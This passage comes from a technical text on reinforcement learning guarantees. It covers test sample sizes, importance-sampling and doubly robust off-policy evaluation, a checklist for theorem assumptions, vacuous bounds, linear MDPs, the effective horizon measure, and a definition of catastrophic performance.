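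For $H = 5$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 4,600 episodes. The number does not depend on $S$ or $A$, so it is the same for a lookup table or a large neural network. The formula allows for the widest possible spread of returns. Under the best policy for the machine, the variance of the return is only 0.646, and the usual normal approximation gives about 250 episodes.

The developer has to fix the policy before the test. If the developer tests many policies and keeps the one with the best average, that average is probably too high. Replacing $2/\delta$ with $2M/\delta$ makes the guarantee hold for all $M$ candidates at once. With 100 candidates, each needs about 10,400 episodes.

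Average returns give little information about rare disasters. If a policy fails in a fraction $p$ of episodes, the probability that it completes $n$ test episodes without failing is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx \ln(20)/n$, or about $3/n$. At 95% confidence, a clean run of 4,600 episodes therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,500. A policy that fails once in 10,000 episodes has a 63% chance of passing that test, and it would fail about 100 times in a million episodes of use. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million at the same confidence takes about three million clean episodes.

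### Testing with somebody else's logs

When a new policy is too risky to run, the developer may have only logs from another policy $b$. Estimating the new policy's value from them is called off-policy evaluation. The basic method, importance sampling, multiplies each logged return by the weight

$$w_{1:H} = \prod_{h=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_h(a_h \mid s_h)}{b_h(a_h \mid s_h)}.$$

The weight is the probability of the whole episode under $\pi$ divided by its probability under $b$. The transition probabilities are the same in both and cancel, so the developer does not need to know them. The weighted average is correct in expectation if the developer knows the logging probabilities and $b$ has a nonzero chance of taking any action that $\pi$ might take.

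The weights can be very large. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives an example with one state and two actions. The logging policy chooses each action with probability 1/2, and the new policy is deterministic. An episode counts only if all its actions match the new policy's, and its weight is then $2^H$, which is 32 for $H = 5$ and about $10^{15}$ for $H = 50$. With 50 steps and 1,000 logged episodes, almost certainly none match. The estimate and its measured spread are then both exactly 0, however good the new policy is.

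A narrow error bar therefore doesn't prove that an estimate is accurate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports an attempt to measure the variance of such weights from 100,000 simulated episodes. The measured variance was lower at 64 steps than at 32, which is impossible for the true variance. The episodes with the largest weights were too rare to show up in the sample.

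Several estimators reduce the variance. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) describes a per-step version of importance sampling, which weights the reward at step $t$ only by the ratios up to step $t$, because later actions cannot affect that reward. Dividing by the average weight lowers the variance further but introduces some bias.

Their doubly robust estimator also uses a rough estimate $\hat Q_h$ of the new policy's action values. Let $w_h$ be the ratio for step $h$ alone and $\hat V_h$ the average of $\hat Q_h$ over the new policy's actions. Starting from $X_{H+1} = 0$, it computes

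$$X_h = \hat V_h(s_h) + w_h\big(r_h + X_{h+1} - \hat Q_h(s_h,a_h)\big)$$

for each logged episode and averages $X_1$. With known logging probabilities, the result is unbiased even if $\hat Q_h$ is wrong, as long as the developer fitted $\hat Q_h$ and chose $\pi$ using other data. A good $\hat Q_h$ removes the noise from the logged choices of action. The noise from random transitions remains, and the weights still magnify it.

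Marginalised importance sampling replaces the product of ratios with a single ratio of occupancies, $d_h^{\pi}(s,a)/d_h^{b}(s,a)$. This requires the Markov property because it treats all paths to the same state alike. When states and actions are finite, Yin and Wang (2020), in *Asymptotically Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the transition probabilities and rewards by counting, then use the estimated transitions to compute the new policy's occupancies step by step. The weights then cancel, so the estimate does not require the logging probabilities.

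The table compares these methods for the machine. The operators who produced the logs chose each action by tossing a fair coin as long as the machine worked. The new policy spares the machine twice and then runs it. The last column gives the number of episodes needed to estimate the value to within 0.1 at 95% confidence, using the normal approximation.

| Method | Needs the Markov property | Needs logging probabilities | Standard deviation per episode | Episodes |
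|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh episodes | No | No | 0.80 | 250 |
| Weights on whole episodes | No | Yes | 19.5 | 147,000 |
| Weights per step | No | Yes | 9.6 | 36,000 |
| Doubly robust, exact action values | No | Yes | 2.5 | 2,400 |
| Marginalised, by counting | Yes | No | 1.25 | 600 |

The exponential growth comes from doing without the Markov property. Kallus and Uehara (2019) prove in *Double Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* that the lowest achievable error generally grows exponentially with the horizon without this property, but polynomially with it. Their estimator combines learned action values with learned occupancy ratios and does not need a finite table. It reaches the lowest possible error for large samples if the errors in both shrink at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, and it still converges to the right value if only one of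 them is correct.

For finite tables, *Towards Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning with Marginalized Importance Sampling* (2019) bounded the mean squared error at order $H^3/n$. Yin and Wang reduced this to $H^2/n$, which matches the Cramér–Rao bound, a limit on the precision of any estimator. Their theorem applies only once there is enough data, about 2,500 episodes for the machine. Yin and Wang left open whether $H^3$ is necessary when there are infinitely many actions.

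No estimator can make up for missing data. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) applies marginalised weights to auditing AI agents and notes that estimates become imprecise when an agent often visits states that rarely appear in the logs.

### A checklist for published guarantees

A developer who relies on a theorem has to check whether the system in use meets its assumptions. The developer can use the first seven questions below to rule out a theorem before doing any arithmetic.

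1. Which policy does it cover? It may be the final policy, a random draw from all the policies in training, every policy that the learner used, or only their average, as with regret.
2. Which value does it limit? Most theorems limit the expected return. A limit on harm needs a theorem about the cost, the tail or the worst case.
3. Which reward does it use? If the developer trained on a proxy, the guarantee concerns the proxy.
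4. Is the horizon known and fixed? A policy that takes more risk in the last three steps needs to know which steps those are. A user who can end a conversation at any time makes that impossible.
5. Does the agent see the whole state? A bound for $S$ states does not cover an operator who sees only a warning light.
6. Do resets restore everything that matters, including machines, bookings and stored notes?
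7. Does the process stay the same after deployment? If a new supplier's machines break in 30% of runs instead of 20%, the policy that was optimal loses 0.11 per episode, and a guarantee with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ no longer holds. Deployment can itself cause such a change, for example when thirty hospital robots share a lift that one robot used during training.
8. What are the constants, and from what sample size does the bound hold? Jiang and Xie warn that a result for unlimited data can hide a factor that grows exponentially with $H$.

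### Bounds too large to use

A bound is vacuous if it promises nothing beyond what the range of the rewards already implies. Take a task with $H = 100$, $S = 1{,}000$ and $A = 10$, and ask for a loss of at most $\varepsilon = 1$, which is 1% of the highest possible return. The standard rate gives

$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2} = 10^{10}$$

episodes, before constants and logarithms. At 1,000 steps per second, collecting them would take about 32 years. With fewer than about $SAH$ = one million episodes, the formula allows a loss of more than 100, which no policy can exceed anyway.

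Testing one finished policy to the same accuracy takes about 18,400 episodes. This measures how good that policy is, but not how much better another might be. The learning bound is over 500,000 times as large, but it also guarantees that the learner finds a nearly optimal policy.

*Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) uses validation episodes to compute a bound for one trained neural-network policy. For the more expert policies, the bounds and the test errors had a correlation above 0.9 in almost all environments.

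*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead starts from the training results of a model whose answers a program can check. Suppose training uses $m$ prompts and $n$ answers to each, and rewards span a range $\Delta$. The average reward on new prompts then differs from the training average by at most about

$$\Delta\Big(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{B}{2m}},$$

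where $B$ grows with the number of bits in a compressed description of the policy. With 10,000 prompts and eight answers to each, this falls below half the reward range only if the description fits into about 3,900 bits. The description can refer to a base model fixed in advance, so it needs to record only what training changed.

### Replacing states and actions with features

Most real tasks have too many states to count, so a theorem must assume that some states resemble others. In a linear MDP, the designer knows a list of $d$ features $\phi_h(s,a)$ for each state and action, and both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in them. *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens* (2025) states this as

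$$r_h(s,a) = \phi_h(s,a)^{\top}\zeta_h, \qquad P_h(s' \mid s,a) = \phi_h(s,a)^{\top}\mu_h(s'),$$

where the learner knows neither $\zeta_h$ nor $\mu_h$. Substituting both into the Bellman equation shows that every policy's action values are linear in the features. The learner can therefore estimate $d$ numbers per step instead of $SA$. An ordinary table is the special case with one feature for each pair of state and action.

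Steier gives the sample size of a standard optimistic method as $d^3H^4/\varepsilon^2$. This has an extra factor of $H$ compared with the tabular rate because states that share features also share estimation errors. For the 100-step task above, 20 features would require $8 \times 10^{11}$ episodes, 80 times as many as the table. The method needs fewer episodes than the table only when there are at most four features. The lower bound on regret over $T$ episodes, $d\sqrt{H^3T}$, corresponds to $d^2H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, or $4 \times 10^8$ for 20 features, so better algorithms can gain from the assumption.

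The assumption is strong because the probability of every next state must be linear in the features. To check it, Steier suggests collecting data with random actions, fitting linear value functions, and measuring on fresh data how far they violate the Bellman equation. If the violations grow with the horizon, the features are inadequate.

Bellman rank is a more general measure. It is defined for a set of candidate value functions and the policies that act greedily on them. Each step has a table with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate. Each entry is the candidate's average violation of the Bellman optimality equation in the states that the row's policy reaches. The Bellman rank is the largest rank of any of these tables. If it is $B$, the violations measured under $B$ suitable policies determine those under all the others, so the guarantees can depend on $B$ instead of the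 number of states. They also assume that the optimal value function is among the candidates.

Jiang and Xie explain that even this may not be enough for methods that fit values backwards by regression. These methods usually need Bellman completeness, meaning that applying the Bellman equation to any candidate value function gives another candidate. Enlarging the set of candidates does not ensure this, because applying the equation to each added function must also give a candidate. Steier writes that completeness can rarely be checked in practice. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pursues guarantees that depend on the set of policies and make no assumptions about the environment.

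Chen and colleagues note that sharp results exist only in relatively basic settings, which do not include large neural networks.

### How well theory predicted deep reinforcement learning

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tested whether such bounds at least predict which tasks are hard. They built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic tasks from Atari games, Procgen games and MiniGrid puzzles. To compute the bounds exactly, they used a program to list every state of every task, tens of millions in some. They then trained PPO and DQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning) for five million steps on each task. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

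In 104 of the tasks, an agent could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value under the policy that acts at random. PPO solved 80 of those 104 tasks, but only 15 of the other 51. The two-action machine has the same property, because the coin-tossing operators' action values are higher for sparing at steps 1 and 2 and for running afterwards. In the version with idling, the random policy's values are misleading at steps 1 and 2, but two further rounds of Bellman optimality updates correct them.

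This finding led to a measure that they called the effective horizon, which has nothing to do with $1/(1-\gamma)$. Imagine a planner that tries every sequence of $k$ actions, completes each one with random actions $m$ times, and keeps the first action of the best sequence. It then does the same at the next step. If $m_k$ is the number of repetitions that gives it at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy, the effective horizon is

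$$H_{\text{eff}} = \min_k\,\big(k + \log_A m_k\big),$$

and the planner needs $H^2A^{H_{\text{eff}}}$ steps. When only one sequence of actions earns anything, $H_{\text{eff}}$ is about $H$. When every correct action earns a reward, it grows only with $\log H$. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, it is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps. The worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$, and both algorithms needed fewer than 1.5 million.

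Across the tasks that PPO solved, the rank correlation between the bound and the actual training time was 0.81 for the effective horizon, 0.24 for the worst-case bound and 0.26 for a bound based on optimistic exploration. The effective-horizon bound was typically off by a factor of 31 and the optimistic bound by a factor of 20, so the effective horizon was better at ranking tasks than at predicting their absolute difficulty. It was also less successful at predicting how a redesigned reward would change the training time, with correlations of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN.

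In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to random transitions. They modified the BRIDGE tasks so that the previous action had a 25% chance of repeating at each step. Their algorithm explores at random, fits the random policy's values with a neural network and applies a few Bellman updates. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of the tasks that both failed to solve.

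Later papers built on the measure. *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation for the result and reports related correlations in 140 small processes. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) proves that actions that represent thinking can shorten the effective horizon in goal-reaching tasks.

The effective horizon helps explain why random exploration often succeeds, but it is of little use to a developer certifying a new system. Computing it exactly requires the full table of states, and the original measure does not account for generalisation from one state to similar ones.

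### Far from optimal or catastrophic

Even a tight bound that passes the checklist only compares the policy with the best one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that this comparison cannot separate a mediocre result from a catastrophic one. A policy can fall far short of the optimum and still be better than having no agent. Comparing it with the worst possible policy does not help either, because that policy describes a malicious agent, and the usual worry is an agent that causes damage while pursuing something else.

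They propose two other reference values. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. The orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Formally, it comes from the probability distribution with the shortest computer program among those independent of the reward. In the building game Minecraft, such a distribution might fill the world with random blocks or with air, and a city that people had built would be gone. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

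$$V \le V^{\emptyset} - \eta\,\big(V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp}\big).$$

In the grid-world example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the baseline value is about 7.8. About 4.1 comes from the good state that people have already created, and 3.7 from the improvements they would go on to make. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves a value of 3.9 is catastrophic to degree one half.

The definition uses discounting, but the same inequality works with undiscounted returns over a fixed horizon. If a theorem limits the loss to $\varepsilon$, it rules out an $\eta$-catastrophe only when

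$$\varepsilon < \big(V^{*} - V^{\emptyset}\big) + \eta\,\big(V^{\emptyset} - V^{\perp}\big).$$

Suppose that, without the agent, an operator would always spare the machine and earn 3, and that the orthogonal value is 0, the return from a broken machine. A guarantee that the loss is at most 0.5 then leaves at least 3.14, which is more than the operator would earn. If the operator would instead have run the machine at the last two steps and earned 3.6, the agent could meet the same guarantee and still do worse than the operator.

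The right-hand side is the least that any $\eta$-catastrophic policy loses in an episode, so dividing a regret bound by it gives an upper limit on the number of episodes in which the learner uses such a policy. With the first operator and $\eta = 0.5$, the right-hand side is $0.64 + 1.5 = 2.14$. The rate $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ allows a regret of 5,000 over 50,000 episodes, so the learner could use a $0.5$-catastrophic policy in up to about 2,300 of them.

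The definition is limited because $V$ is an average. In the grid world, an agent with a 1% chance of reducing the value to 0 and a 99% chance of raising it to 8 has an average value of 7.92. This is above the baseline, so the definition does not classify the agent's performance as catastrophic.
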